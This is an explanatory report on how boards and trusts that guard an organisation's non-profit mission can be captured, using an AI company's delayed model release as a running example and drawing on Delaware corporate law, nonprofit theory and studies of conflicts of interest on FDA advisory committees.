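# Financial disinterest and self-perpetuating selection in bodies that guard an organisation's mission

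## What mission-guarding bodies are and how they can be captured

A mission-guarding body is a board, trust or committee with legal power to hold an organisation to a stated purpose other than profit. Charities and universities have had such bodies for centuries, and some large companies have a foundation above them that does similar work. Among AI developers, OpenAI has a nonprofit board and Anthropic has a trust. These bodies often have two rules. Members may not have a personal economic stake in how the organisation performs, which makes them financially disinterested, and they choose their own successors, which makes the body self-perpetuating.

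Suppose a company has promised in its charter to develop AI for the public's benefit, and it has a new model ready to sell. Late tests suggest that the model could help criminals break into hospital computers. The engineers want three more months to fix the problem. The delay would cost the company $200 million and might let a rival get ahead. Who should decide whether to delay the release?

The chief executive knows the product best, but their bonus, shares and reputation depend on the launch. The shareholders would bear the $200 million and almost none of the harm to hospitals. A regulator may have no power over the matter or hear of it too late. That leaves a board, but then it matters who picks its members and what they stand to gain.

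### Boards, trustees and their duties

A corporation's board of directors hires and fires the chief executive and approves major decisions. Trustees do similar work for a trust, an arrangement in which someone holds property for other people or for a purpose. Directors and trustees both owe fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of people who control something that they may not use for their own benefit. Ostrower (2014), in *Boards as an Accountability Mechanism*, lists three such duties for the board of a US nonprofit: care, which means staying informed and using independent judgment; loyalty, which means putting the organisation's interests before one's own; and obedience, which means keeping to the mission and the law.

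The duty of obedience ought to settle the question of the delay. Sasso's *Searching for Trust in the Not-for-Profit Boardroom* (2003) treats it as roughly equivalent to a company's duty to enhance shareholder value, but hardly anyone can enforce it. Shareholders can sue directors who betray them, whereas a nonprofit has no shareholders and its clients usually have no right to sue, so enforcement falls mostly to state officials. Sasso describes this situation with a phrase from the title of Evelyn Brody's *Agents Without Principals* (1996), meaning that the directors act on someone's behalf but nobody can say whose.

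Companies have the opposite problem, because their directors clearly work for the stockholders. In an ordinary corporation in Delaware, where many large US companies have their legal home, directors may consider other people's interests only so far as this serves the stockholders' financial interests, according to *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley. Such a board could not openly put the hospitals ahead of the stockholders, but it could still delay the model by arguing that a scandal would cost more than $200 million, and courts defer heavily to business judgments of that kind.

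A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Delaware created the form in 2013. In July 2026 the state's Court of Chancery applied the balancing rule to a change of control, where directors of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price for stockholders. The board of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, had approved a deal that would raise two lenders' combined stake from 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued. The court refused to impose a duty to maximise value, the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) reported that day.

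So a PBC's board may delay the model, but the law barely requires it to. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the hospitals. Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares, or in a listed company $2 million worth if that is less, can sue over how directors balance the competing interests. A director satisfies the balancing duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it.

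"Disinterested" is a weak standard here. Mondaq's *Delaware Amends DGCL Section 144 to Add Safe Harbors* quotes Delaware's general definition, which depends on whether a director has a material interest in the particular transaction. The PBC subchapter adds that owning stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest when directors balance profit against the mission, so a director with a fortune in the company's shares may vote on the delay. The PBC form lets directors put the mission first, but they are still elected by stockholders, who have bought a claim on the profits.

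A company can change who elects its directors by putting voting shares into a purpose trust, whose trustees then vote those shares. The trustees serve a stated purpose rather than beneficiaries, who in an ordinary trust can go to court if the trustees misbehave. Delaware's statute, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, instead provides for an "enforcer", named by the trust document or appointed by the Court of Chancery, to hold the trustees to the trust's terms. The Oregon State Bar's *Stewardship Trusts* (2025) describes businesses that have a purpose trust as owner so that the people who make the decisions do not directly benefit when profits rise.

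### Why give up profits, and why have a board at all

Someone who gives $100 to famine relief cannot see whether the food arrives, so the charity could keep $60 without the donor knowing. Henry Hansmann built a theory of nonprofits on this problem in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a recent article in the Columbia Law Review, describes his as the leading economic theory. He called the problem contract failure, because a contract gives little protection to people who cannot check what they have paid for. The remedy is a ban on distributing profits, called the nondistribution constraint. A nonprofit may earn a surplus and pay reasonable wages, but it may not hand the surplus to the people who control it. A manager cannot pocket the money saved by skimping on food, so she has less reason to skimp and donors can give with more confidence.

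*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, an early reply to the theory, accepts a refined form of contract failure for donors but argues that nonprofits which serve paying customers solve some other problem. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) rejects more of the theory. It finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and holds that Hansmann's followers err in method when they compare a nonprofit manager's gain from cheating with a for-profit manager's. The comparison could mislead because a small gain is enough to tempt a manager who runs almost no risk of discovery, while a large one may not tempt a manager whom customers and rivals watch closely.

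A bar on financial stakes applies Hansmann's ban to a few people rather than a whole organisation. The AI company in the example can pay dividends like any other company, and only its guardians are barred from receiving them. This is weaker than the ban in a true nonprofit in one respect, because everyone around the guardians, from the chief executive to the newest investor, still gains from an early launch and has a reason to pressure them.

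Taking away the profit motive also creates a problem, because if nobody owns the organisation, nobody's own wealth is at risk when its managers waste money or stray from its purpose. *Separation of Ownership and Control*, by the economists Fama and Jensen (1983), sets out to explain how such organisations survive. It starts with "residual claimants", the people entitled to whatever remains after an organisation has paid everyone with a fixed claim. In a company these are the shareholders, but a nonprofit has none.

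Fama and Jensen divide every decision into four steps. For a new model, a product team proposes a launch date (initiation), somebody approves it (ratification), staff release the model (implementation), and somebody checks the result and rewards or punishes those responsible (monitoring). A shopkeeper can take all four steps herself because she bears the losses from her own mistakes. Managers who handle other people's money don't bear those losses, so Fama and Jensen hypothesise that in organisations run by such managers, the people who initiate and implement a decision do not also have sole power to ratify and monitor it. At the top of the organisation, a board does the ratifying and monitoring. They find boards in listed companies, large law partnerships, mutual savings banks and nonprofits, even in a small theatre where one artistic director makes nearly every choice.

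Nonprofits need an unusual sort of board, though. When the managers of a listed company do badly, an outsider can buy up the shares and throw them out. Fama and Jensen think this threat is why a company can safely seat its own executives on the board. A nonprofit has no shares to buy, so a board of insiders and their chosen experts could share out the donations among themselves without fear of a takeover. Hence, on their account, nonprofit boards have few or no voting insiders, often approve their own new members, and consist largely of substantial donors who serve without pay. The giving matters because a trustee who keeps putting in her own money or time shows other donors that she takes the job seriously.

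Fama and Jensen infer all this from which kinds of organisation persist, and they support it with examples rather than a statistical test. Later data fit one part of the argument. Ostrower's survey of more than 5,100 US nonprofits found that boards on which the chief executive had a vote were less active in several areas, including financial oversight, and were not more active in any. The survey does not establish whether the vote weakens the board or whether weak boards grant the vote. The argument about self-perpetuation is weaker. Fama and Jensen give a good reason why managers should not pick the board, but they say much less about who corrects a board that picks its own members and goes wrong.

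### Five routes of capture

A body is captured when it serves the interests of someone it exists to check. Capture can happen without a bribe or even a conscious choice, and it can come from at least five sources.

The most obvious way such a body can be captured is through its members' own money. If a three-month delay would take $200 million off the company's value, a director who owns half a percent of the shares would lose $1 million by voting for it. An independent director has no job with the company and no other material tie to its management, but may still own many shares. A financially disinterested member neither gains nor loses personally from how the organisation performs. Members of nonprofit boards can have a financial interest too, for example by doing business with the organisation. About a fifth of the nonprofits in Ostrower's survey had bought or rented something from a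 board member or a board member's company in the previous two years, as had over 40% of those that spent more than $10 million a year. Many of these deals were at or below the market price, so the figures measure exposure to the risk rather than abuse.

Management can capture a body even when its members have no money at stake. The chief executive's staff write the briefing on the hospital problem, decide which test results go into it and schedule the meeting for the day before launch. Part-time members who have only that briefing will tend to agree with it. Fama and Jensen observe that in listed companies, managers also nominate the outside directors when things are going well. A self-perpetuating body can refuse management that role, though it may still choose from a list the chief executive suggested.

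Investors and donors can exert influence through their votes, where they have them, and through their control of future funding. Ostrower notes that donors, unlike clients, can stop giving or attach conditions, and that some boards tell their members to "give, get, or get off". This complicates Fama and Jensen's picture of the donor-trustee as the reliable guardian, because the gifts that prove her commitment also give her a say over what the mission means. In a company that needs billions for computing, an investor can put similar pressure on guardians who have no financial stake in it by warning that if they delay a model, there may be no money for the next one.

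A faction within the body can capture it without outside help. Five members might split three to two over how to interpret the mission. If the majority fills each vacancy with people who agree with it, the body becomes unanimous once the two dissenters leave, and no elector can reverse that. Such disputes need not be about money. Sasso recounts that the artistic director of the Long Wharf Theatre resigned in 2001 after a struggle with the board's chair, and that she called the struggle "a philosophical conflict about governance".

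The last group is political appointers. When a governor or minister fills the seats, as governors do at many US state universities, a change of government can change the mission even if its wording stays the same. Sasso has a similar worry about nonprofits. She argues that much of their value lies in serving interests that the majority does not share, and that pressure to conform weakens those interests. An official who has just won an election is poorly placed to protect against that pressure.

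| Route of capture | Bar on financial stakes | Members choose successors | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' own money | Main remedy | No help | Pay, later jobs, relatives' holdings |
| Management | Removes share-based rewards | Denies management a vote on seats | Control of information and agenda |
| Investors or donors | Members do not share investors' gains | Denies them a vote on seats | Threats to withhold funds |
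| A faction within the body | No help | Makes it worse | A majority can fill every vacancy |
| Political appointers | No help | Main remedy | Pressure through laws and contracts |

### Why the rules often come as a pair

In principle, a body could adopt either rule without the other. It could bar its members from owning shares but let shareholders elect them, or it could let members choose their successors but allow them all to hold stock. Either rule alone has an obvious weakness.

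Barring members from holding a financial stake does not fully protect them from investors' influence, because someone still has to choose the members, and an organisation without owners has no natural electorate. If the company's investors vote, a member who owns no shares but wants another term has a reason to please them. Employees with stock options would have the same influence if they voted. Self-perpetuating selection, in which members choose their own successors, removes this incentive. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, compare the way that trust fills its seats to the practice of a hospital board, and Ostrower reports that most US nonprofit boards are self-perpetuating.

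Of the two features, self-perpetuating selection is probably the more dangerous to have alone, without a bar on members' financial interests. Members who held shares could choose others who held shares and vote for every launch, without facing an election in which anyone could object. The bar removes the most obvious incentive for members to run the body for their own benefit.

A body that guards a mission can be financially disinterested without choosing its own members. Many churches let parishioners elect the board, and alumni choose some trustees at a number of universities. These electors have no dividends to protect, and they can vote out a bad board. But this works only where such a group exists and cares about the organisation. An AI company whose declared beneficiary is humanity cannot hold an election among all its beneficiaries.

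Combining financial disinterest with self-perpetuating selection removes every form of discipline that Fama and Jensen found in the listed company. The members hold no shares that could lose value, answer to no voters and face no threat of takeover. Courts, reputation and any limits the founders wrote into the rules still constrain them, but otherwise they must supervise themselves. In Ostrower's survey, where most boards were self-perpetuating, fewer than a fifth of respondents said that their board monitored its own performance very actively, and 45% said that it was not even somewhat active in doing so.

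## Rules against holding a financial stake

A rule that "no member may have a financial interest in the company" is hard to apply. Suppose that one of the guardians deciding whether to delay the AI model owns no shares in the company, but her husband works there, the company's grants cover a third of the budget of the institute she runs, and her pension fund owns shares in the company's largest supplier. Whoever drafts the rule has to decide which of these interests count, whether the rule binds every member or only most of them, how many years it covers, and what a member with a forbidden interest must do.

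### What counts as a stake

A rule that mentions only shares does not cover options or rights to a fixed fraction of the profits, which also give their holders a financial stake. A shareholder gains and loses in proportion to the company's value. An option, which is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, can react much more sharply. If shares trade at $100 and a member has options to buy 100,000 of them at $90, she would make $1 million by using her options today, but nothing if the share price fell 20% to $80. A right to a fixed fraction of the profits works more like a share, but people can hold one without owning any shares.

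A lender gets the same repayment whether the new model sells well or very well, so she normally has less to lose from a delay than a shareholder does, and more to fear from a scandal that bankrupts the company. But a loan can turn into ownership. Vice Chancellor Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, described how this happened at MPower, the student lender whose deal the Delaware court reviewed. Besides their shares, the two funds behind the deal held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt. Early in 2025 MPower urgently needed cash to comply with the terms of its loans, and the funds offered $20 million and a right to convert their debt into shares at about a seventh of the price in the 2021 funding round. Counting only the funds' shares would have missed most of what they stood to gain.

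A member can also have a stake through another firm. Suppose she works for a company that sells chips to the AI developer. Her employer may lose an order if the launch is delayed. A stake in a rival gives her the opposite incentive. If she owns $1 million of shares in a competitor whose value rises by 5% when the launch slips, she gains $50,000 from a delay. She then has a reason to vote for delays whether or not the hospitals are at risk, though this may look harmless in a body whose job is to be cautious.

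Grants are easy to overlook because the member takes none of the money home. Bodies that guard a mission tend to recruit academics and heads of charities, whose institutes a company can fund. A director of a research institute with twenty staff may care more about a $3 million grant than about a few thousand dollars of her own. A thorough list would also include the holdings and jobs of close relatives, and any future job the company has promised the member.

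Some conflicts of interest involve no money. Aprill and Horwitz (2025), in *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits*, distinguish fiduciaries who are disloyal because they take a personal benefit from those who are disloyal because their allegiances are inconsistent. One of their examples is a student on a university's board who votes as the students' representative. On their reading of the law, she fails in her duty to serve the university's interests in light of its purposes. A guardian of an AI company could likewise feel that she owes her vote to a political movement or to her own research field. A bar on financial stakes does not address this, and a rule broad enough to cover it would probably exclude most people who know enough about AI to be useful.

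### How many members, and for how long

California allows some conflicted directors but limits their number. Under the California Legislature's *Corporations Code section 5227*, at most 49% of the directors of a nonprofit public benefit corporation (a kind of charity, unlike Delaware's for-profit PBC) may be "interested persons". These are people the corporation has paid for services performed in the past twelve months, as employees, contractors or otherwise, and their close relatives, including in-laws. Reasonable pay for serving as a director does not count. The other directors therefore always have a majority. A board of five may have two interested directors, and a board of ten may have four.

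The test covers only pay for services, so a director may own shares in a company that the charity controls, or expect a job there next year, and still count as disinterested. A chief executive who left thirteen months ago may also count as disinterested. The section does not mention payments to a director's firm or grants to her institute, although a court might read the words "or otherwise" broadly enough to cover them.

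Requiring a majority of members to be disinterested also gives less protection than one might expect. Suppose two members of a five-person body own shares and always vote to launch, while the other three are each equally likely to vote either way. The launch then needs only one of the three to support it, which happens 87.5% of the time. If the two shareholders may not vote, the launch needs two of the three, and the chance of approval falls to 50%. A majority rule therefore works much better when combined with a ban on conflicted votes, as OpenAI did for its nonprofit board in 2019.

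Stock exchanges also use a majority rule, with a longer look-back period. The New York Stock Exchange's manual for listed companies (NYSE, 2026) requires most directors to be independent, and every member of the audit, pay and nominating committees. A company is exempt from much of this if one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors. A director is not independent if she has worked for the company in the last three years, or if it paid her more than $120,000 in any twelve months of that period, apart from directors' fees and pensions. Similar tests apply to her immediate family, which includes anyone who shares her home, except domestic employees. This covers an unmarried partner who lives with her, whom California's list does not mention.

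The exchange's test for business dealings is loose for large suppliers. A director fails it if she works for a firm whose dealings with the company exceeded $1 million or 2% of the firm's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three years. A chipmaker with revenue of $1 billion could therefore sell the AI company $19 million of chips a year without disqualifying an employee who sits on the AI company's board. Gifts to charities do not count as dealings, and the company only has to disclose large gifts to a charity where an independent director is an executive. NYSE does tell boards to consider whether such relationships are material, so in both cases the board itself judges whether the director is independent.

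These tests differ most from a bar on financial stakes in how they treat share ownership. According to the manual, even a significant shareholding does not by itself prevent a director from being independent, because the concern is independence from management. This makes sense for an ordinary company, where a director with $10 million in shares has a strong reason to dismiss a chief executive who wastes the company's money. But she has an equally strong reason to vote against a costly delay, so a company can truthfully call all its directors independent even when each of them would lose a lot of money by putting the mission first.

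Neither California's limit nor the exchange's tests cover a stake that a member acquires later. A member could vote for a launch in March and join the company in September with $5 million in stock. The U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 4941* contains a narrow rule on future payments. It penalises agreements by a private foundation, a charity that usually depends on a few large donors, to pay a government official. An offer of a job after government service is exempt only if the official is leaving within 90 days. A mission-guarding body could forbid its members to discuss jobs with the company while they serve, and bar them from taking a job or shares for a year or two afterwards. But many people with the right knowledge hope to work for one of a handful of AI developers, and some would refuse the seat.

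### Bans on deals, and Delaware's exemption for shares

The clause about officials is a small part of section 4941, which exists mainly to stop insiders from doing business with a private foundation, which the U.S. Code calls self-dealing. The foundation may not buy property from its insiders, sell or lease property to them, lend them money or let them use its assets. The ban usually applies even if the price is fair. Exceptions include interest-free loans to the foundation for its charitable work, and pay for personal services that the foundation reasonably needs, as long as the pay is not excessive.

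The penalties are taxes. Suppose a trustee sells the foundation an office building for its market value of $1 million. He owes 10% of that, $100,000, for each year or part of a year until he undoes the sale or the tax authorities act. If he fails to undo it in time, he owes another 200%, or $2 million. A fellow manager who knowingly took part owes 5% a year, unless she had reasonable cause and did not act wilfully, and one who refuses to help undo the deal owes 50%. Each of these taxes on managers is capped at $20,000 per deal, but the self-dealer's taxes have no maximum, according to the IRS's *Taxes on self-dealing*. The trustee could therefore lose far more than he gained, while the colleagues who let him do it risk fairly little, which is a weakness in a body that relies on its members to supervise one another.

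Section 4941 also does not cover most of the situations that worry the designers of a mission-guarding body, because it bars transactions, not holdings. For example, a trustee might own shares in a company that the foundation controls and vote against a delay to protect the share price. The ban would not ordinarily apply to her, because she has bought nothing from the foundation and taken nothing out of it.

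Under Delaware law, owning shares does not by itself give a director of a public benefit corporation (PBC) a conflict of interest. The Delaware Code makes an exception only to the extent that the shares would create a conflict in an ordinary corporation, which is probably narrow. It might cover a director with a special class of shares that a merger would pay off first, but common stock in an ordinary corporation gives a director the same interests as the stockholders she serves. A PBC director has to weigh the stockholders' interests against those of everyone else the company affects. Common stock gives her a financial reason to favour the stockholders, but the subchapter still treats her as neutral.

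There is a practical argument for not treating share ownership as a conflict of interest. Founders and investors sit on the boards of most young companies, and a director of a PBC gets legal protection for balancing decisions only if she is disinterested. If owning shares made directors conflicted, few start-ups could use the form safely. The Code also protects a director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests properly. By default, that failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules that shield directors from damages and cover their legal costs, though a company can set a stricter standard in its charter. A PBC that wants financially disinterested guardians has to add that requirement itself.

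### Exclusion, divestment, recusal and disclosure

A member with a conflict of interest can leave the body, give up the interest, stay out of the decision, or disclose the interest and still vote. These options differ in how well they protect the decision from the conflict and in how much of a burden they impose.

| Response | What the member does | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
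| Exclusion | Never joins, or resigns | Employment and other lasting ties | Fewer qualified candidates |
| Divestment | Sells the interest and stays | Shares with a ready market | Shares in a private company may have no buyer |
| Recusal | Withdraws from one decision | A single contract or grant | A shareholder would have to withdraw from almost everything |
| Disclosure | Tells the others, then votes | Small interests that are hard to avoid | The incentive remains |

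Recusal suits a conflict that arises occasionally. A member whose sister owns a catering firm can leave the room when the catering contract comes up. Recusal is impractical for members who own shares in the company, because nearly every important decision affects the share price. They would have to sit out nearly all of those decisions, and if three of five members owned shares, the other two would decide alone, provided the rules allowed a quorum of two. The realistic choice is therefore to exclude shareholders or require them to sell their shares.

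Recusal suited the MPower case fairly well. When the board first voted on the funds' proposal, the two directors whom one of the funds had designated withdrew from the vote. The board then gave the matter to a committee of three directors whom even the plaintiffs accepted as disinterested. But in the plaintiffs' account, which the court had to take as true at that stage, one of the recused directors objected when a company lawyer recommended putting the deal to the stockholders and the chief executive agreed. Holders of more than half of the stock later asked for a vote, but MPower never held one. The opinion does not establish that the director's objection settled the matter. As Cook recounts it, he also advised the committee to hire its own lawyer, which probably made it more independent. Still, a member who gives up her vote may keep a say in how the others decide. A strict recusal rule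 would also bar her from joining the discussion, choosing advisers and setting the agenda.

It would probably also keep her out of the room. Some colleges seat students on their boards without a vote, and Cooper Union in New York also excuses its student representative from certain discussions. Aprill and Horwitz warn that even a non-voting member's presence can distort a board's decisions. The body loses her knowledge when she leaves, but she can answer written questions beforehand.

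Delaware's general corporation law relies on disclosure and on approval by others. The state overhauled this part of its law on 25 March 2025, and Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025) called the change perhaps one of the law's most significant revisions. When a director has an interest in a deal, the company can now protect the deal from challenge if it tells the whole board or a committee the material facts, including the director's role in arranging it, and disinterested directors then approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. This method covers one transaction at a time, and like recusal it works only while enough disinterested directors remain.

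Divestment is often complicated. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so a former employee who joins its mission-guarding body may need months or years to get rid of hers. Once the shares trade publicly, they are easy to sell, but a member who has just learned about the hospital problem cannot lawfully sell before the public hears of it. The simplest solution is for her to finish the sale before she takes her seat and sees any confidential information.

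### How small a stake is harmless?

The following example is illustrative. A mission-guarding body is considering a decision that would cut the company's value by 20%. One member owns $10 million of the company's shares. Another has a $500,000 pension fund, of which 3% is in the company. Each member's loss is the size of her savings in question, times the fraction invested in the company, times the fall in its value:

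- Direct shareholder: $10,000,000 × 100% × 20% = $2,000,000
- Pension saver: $500,000 × 3% × 20% = $3,000

The shareholder would lose more than 600 times as much. The pension saver's $3,000 is 0.6% of her fund, which is about what a fund of shares can gain or lose on an ordinary day. She would get $1,500 of it back if the fund also had 6% in rival companies whose value rose by 5% because of the decision. A literal ban on any stake would exclude the saver as well as the shareholder, so the body would lose a good member in order to remove an incentive that she might never notice.

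If the limit were only a percentage of the member's wealth, someone with $2 billion could keep the $10 million in shares, because a $2 million loss is only 0.1% of her fortune. A limit in dollars alone would ignore differences in wealth, since a $50,000 stake might be trivial to a retired banker but half the savings of a young researcher. Setting both limits and applying whichever is lower is safer.

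The kind of holding matters as well as its size. A member chose her own shares and can usually sell them, but she did not choose what her pension fund bought. A sensible rule might therefore ban direct interests of any size, including options, profit rights and loans to the company. It could permit broad funds that she does not manage, as long as her stake in the company through them stays below $25,000 or 5% of her savings, whichever is less. These limits are illustrative and do not come from any of the laws discussed here. The pension saver has $15,000 in the company and would be within the limit. Someone with $5 million in the same fund has $150,000 in the company and would lose $30,000 from the decision, so she would have to move most of her money into funds that exclude the company.

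A stock-market listing makes a financial stake harder to avoid. While a company is private, a member can come close to a zero stake by refusing its shares. After a listing, funds that track the whole market buy the shares automatically, and a professor may have no control over what her university's pension plan holds. Anthropic, whose trust has five financially disinterested trustees, is about to face this problem. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October and plans to list its shares on Nasdaq. The International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* cites media reports of a possible valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. At that size, a great many pension funds could soon hold its shares.

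Even before a listing, an ordinary saver may have some stake in Anthropic. Strategic partners hold much of one class of its shares, and anyone whose fund owns shares in a listed partner has a tiny indirect interest. Any workable definition of "financially disinterested" therefore allows some stake, at least implicitly, and the founders would do well to write down how much before the listing. Otherwise the members will have to decide how large an exception to allow themselves, with their own pensions in mind.

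### Who checks, and what happens on a breach

Enforcement usually starts with a form on which each member lists her interests when she joins and every year after that, and she reports any change in between. Somebody then has to decide whether she qualifies. At companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, the board makes that decision for each of its directors. In a self-perpetuating body, the colleagues who picked her would decide, and they may be reluctant to look hard. An outside law firm or accountant who could see members' brokerage statements would be a better judge, though members would give up some privacy.

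Charities often do less than this. In Ostrower's survey, 40% of the nonprofits that had financial dealings with board members had no written policy on conflicts of interest. Small organisations were more likely than large ones to have other board members review such deals, but they often did so without written guidelines. Large organisations were more likely to have a policy, but many did not check deals against it in advance. Ostrower also reports that shortages of staff and money have limited how far state and federal regulators can use their powers.

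That leaves the courts, and access to them varies. In *Turner v. Victoria*, Guerrero (2023) explained for the California Supreme Court that a director of a nonprofit public benefit corporation may sue over self-dealing by fellow directors or a breach of the charitable trust. The people who may sue over a breach of trust can also enforce the 49% limit. A judge can then order the election of more directors, enlarge the board or remove members. But the California Legislature provided that a breach of the limit does not affect the validity of any transaction, which protects outsiders who dealt with the charity in good faith. If a board with too many interested directors had licensed out a dangerous model, the judge could therefore replace the directors, but the licence would stand.

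In Delaware, the burden falls on stockholders, who know little about a director's finances. To challenge a PBC's balancing decision, they must put forward facts suggesting that the directors were conflicted or uninformed, or that the decision was indefensible. The plaintiffs in the MPower case owned nearly 30% of the common stock and still lost at the first stage. They had conceded that the committee was disinterested and offered no facts to show that it had failed to inform itself about the interests of students and others. Cook observed that they could have asked to inspect the company's books but had not.

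The penalty for a breach should depend on how it came about, since a member may inherit shares or her pension fund may buy them. Under New York Stock Exchange rules, a director on a pay committee who stops being independent for reasons outside her reasonable control may stay on it until the next annual meeting or for a year, whichever is sooner, provided that most of the committee is still independent and the company promptly notifies the exchange. A mission-guarding body could give its members a shorter period, perhaps 60 days, to sell, and bar them from voting until they do.

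A member who hides shares should lose her seat and hand over her profit. Removal alone is not enough, because a member who made $2 million by voting for a launch might happily accept it. The foundation rules suggest the further remedy by analogy, since they require a self-dealer to leave the foundation no worse off than if he had acted under the highest fiduciary standards.

The vote itself is harder to repair. Suppose the body rejected the delay by three votes to two, and one of the three turns out to have owned shares. Without her, the vote would have been a tie. The body can vote again, but by then the company may have sold the model to thousands of customers, and the criminals may have it too. If a decision can't be reversed, members' interests have to be checked before the vote. Members should confirm them in writing immediately beforehand, and someone who isn't a member should verify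 what they wrote before voting begins.

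## Whether a financial stake changes members' decisions

A member who would lose $2 million if a launch slips has an obvious reason to vote against the delay. Few boards publish their votes, so it is hard to find out whether members in that position actually vote that way. The best evidence comes from drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes some questions about medicines to advisory committees of outside experts, who discuss the data in public and often vote on whether the agency should approve a drug. Many of these experts consult for drug companies or own shares in them. Officials read the declared ties aloud at the start of a meeting, so researchers can match them to the votes.

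### Votes on drug committees

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined transcripts of all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict, yet recusals were rare. The voting analysis covers the 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. Excluding voters with a tie to the drug's maker or a competitor would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, made it more favourable at 8 and left it unchanged at 4, but would not have changed the result at any meeting.

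Much of the gap between 31 and 8 may come from arithmetic rather than bias. If a panel votes 12–0 for a drug and three of the twelve have ties, removing them cuts the margin from 12 to 9 whatever their motives were. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), a study the FDA commissioned, repeated the analysis on 172 meetings up to March 2008. Removing everyone with a tie to the product's maker made the vote less favourable at 49 meetings and more favourable at 19. Without the unanimous votes, those counts were 19 and 18.

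The larger sample also weakened the finding that conflicts never change a result. Removing all the conflicted voters changed 7 of 139 outcomes. Six of those changes created or broke a tie. The seventh reversed a 2007 vote on FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, in which a panel had decided 9–6 that the benefits would exceed the risks in children aged one to four with no history of wheezing.

Lurie and colleagues also compared members with others at the same meeting. Those with any tie were 10% more likely to vote for the drug. Oddly, this difference came from members tied to the drug's competitors, who were 20% more likely to support it. Members tied to the drug's own maker seemed less likely to support it, but only 11 meetings allowed that comparison, and the uncertainty range was from 61% less likely to 39% more likely. In the larger sample, the same method showed no statistically significant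 differences, though a simulation again showed that members tied to competitors voted for the drug more often than chance would explain.

The FDA concluded that members tend to vote against their financial interests. Lurie and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a tie to any drug company may be a sign of a favourable attitude to the industry. If so, making a member sell her shares would remove her incentive but not change her attitude.

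Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members with ties only to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, from members who also had ties to its competitors. Compared with members without ties, those tied only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting favourably (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no), and those who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had almost five times the odds. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

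If a member without ties is equally likely to vote yes or no, an odds ratio of 1.49 raises the chance of a yes vote from 50% to about 60%, and a seat on the sponsor's advisory board raises it to 83%. Holding a few shares may matter less than serving on a board that meets the company's staff and helps with its plans. But companies presumably invite people who already like their products, which may partly explain the larger figure.

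### Why the results seem to differ

The results of Lurie and colleagues and of Pham-Kanter are compatible, although the first are often read as showing that conflicts of interest don't matter and the second as showing that they do. If a conflict raises a member's chance of voting yes from 50% to 60%, it adds a tenth of a vote on average. Two such members on a panel of twelve add a fifth of a vote, which will rarely change the result. Conflicts can therefore bias individual members' votes but have almost no effect on the panel's decisions.

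The studies also group members differently. Ackerley and colleagues, who reused the 2006 study's method, counted a member with ties to both the sponsor and a competitor in each category. A consultant to five firms does not depend much on any of them, and a gain for one may be a loss for another. Grouping such consultants with members who work only for the sponsor would hide an effect that occurs only among the sponsor's own consultants. Still, the estimates for exclusive and mixed ties, 1.49 and 1.16, are not far apart, so the difference between them is less certain than the bias among members tied only to the sponsor.

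An average over many meetings can also hide the few votes that matter most. Lurie and colleagues describe a 2005 meeting, held after the period they studied, at which a panel considered whether three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors were too dangerous for the heart to stay on sale. The drugs were favoured in 93% of the votes by people who had taken consulting fees from the makers, against 56% of the votes by people without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

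Later research has not settled the matter. In *FDA Advisory Committees*, Golec and Cooper (2015) compared members' votes with the FDA's final decisions and found that when the agency approved a drug, conflicted members were about 40% less likely than others to disagree. They take this as a sign that conflicted members may vote better. The FDA's decision is a poor test of that, because the agency usually follows the panels. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that when the agency departs from the panels, it tends to be more willing to approve. A member biased towards approval would therefore agree with most of its approvals. *FDA Panels*, by the National Research Center for Women & Families, also points out that the institute that published Golec and Cooper's report got its funding from a former chief executive of the drug company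 G.D. Searle.

In a later article, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. When they used a broader definition, conflicted members were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and called the evidence on members' votes mixed. In testimony published by CSPI (2024), the consumer group he had joined, Lurie still called the relationship he had found "small". The evidence is similar for the panels that write guidelines for doctors. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a review which found that guidelines were 26% more likely to make a favourable recommendation when there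 was a conflict of interest, but with a range from 7% less likely to 69% more likely.

### How a stake can bias an honest person

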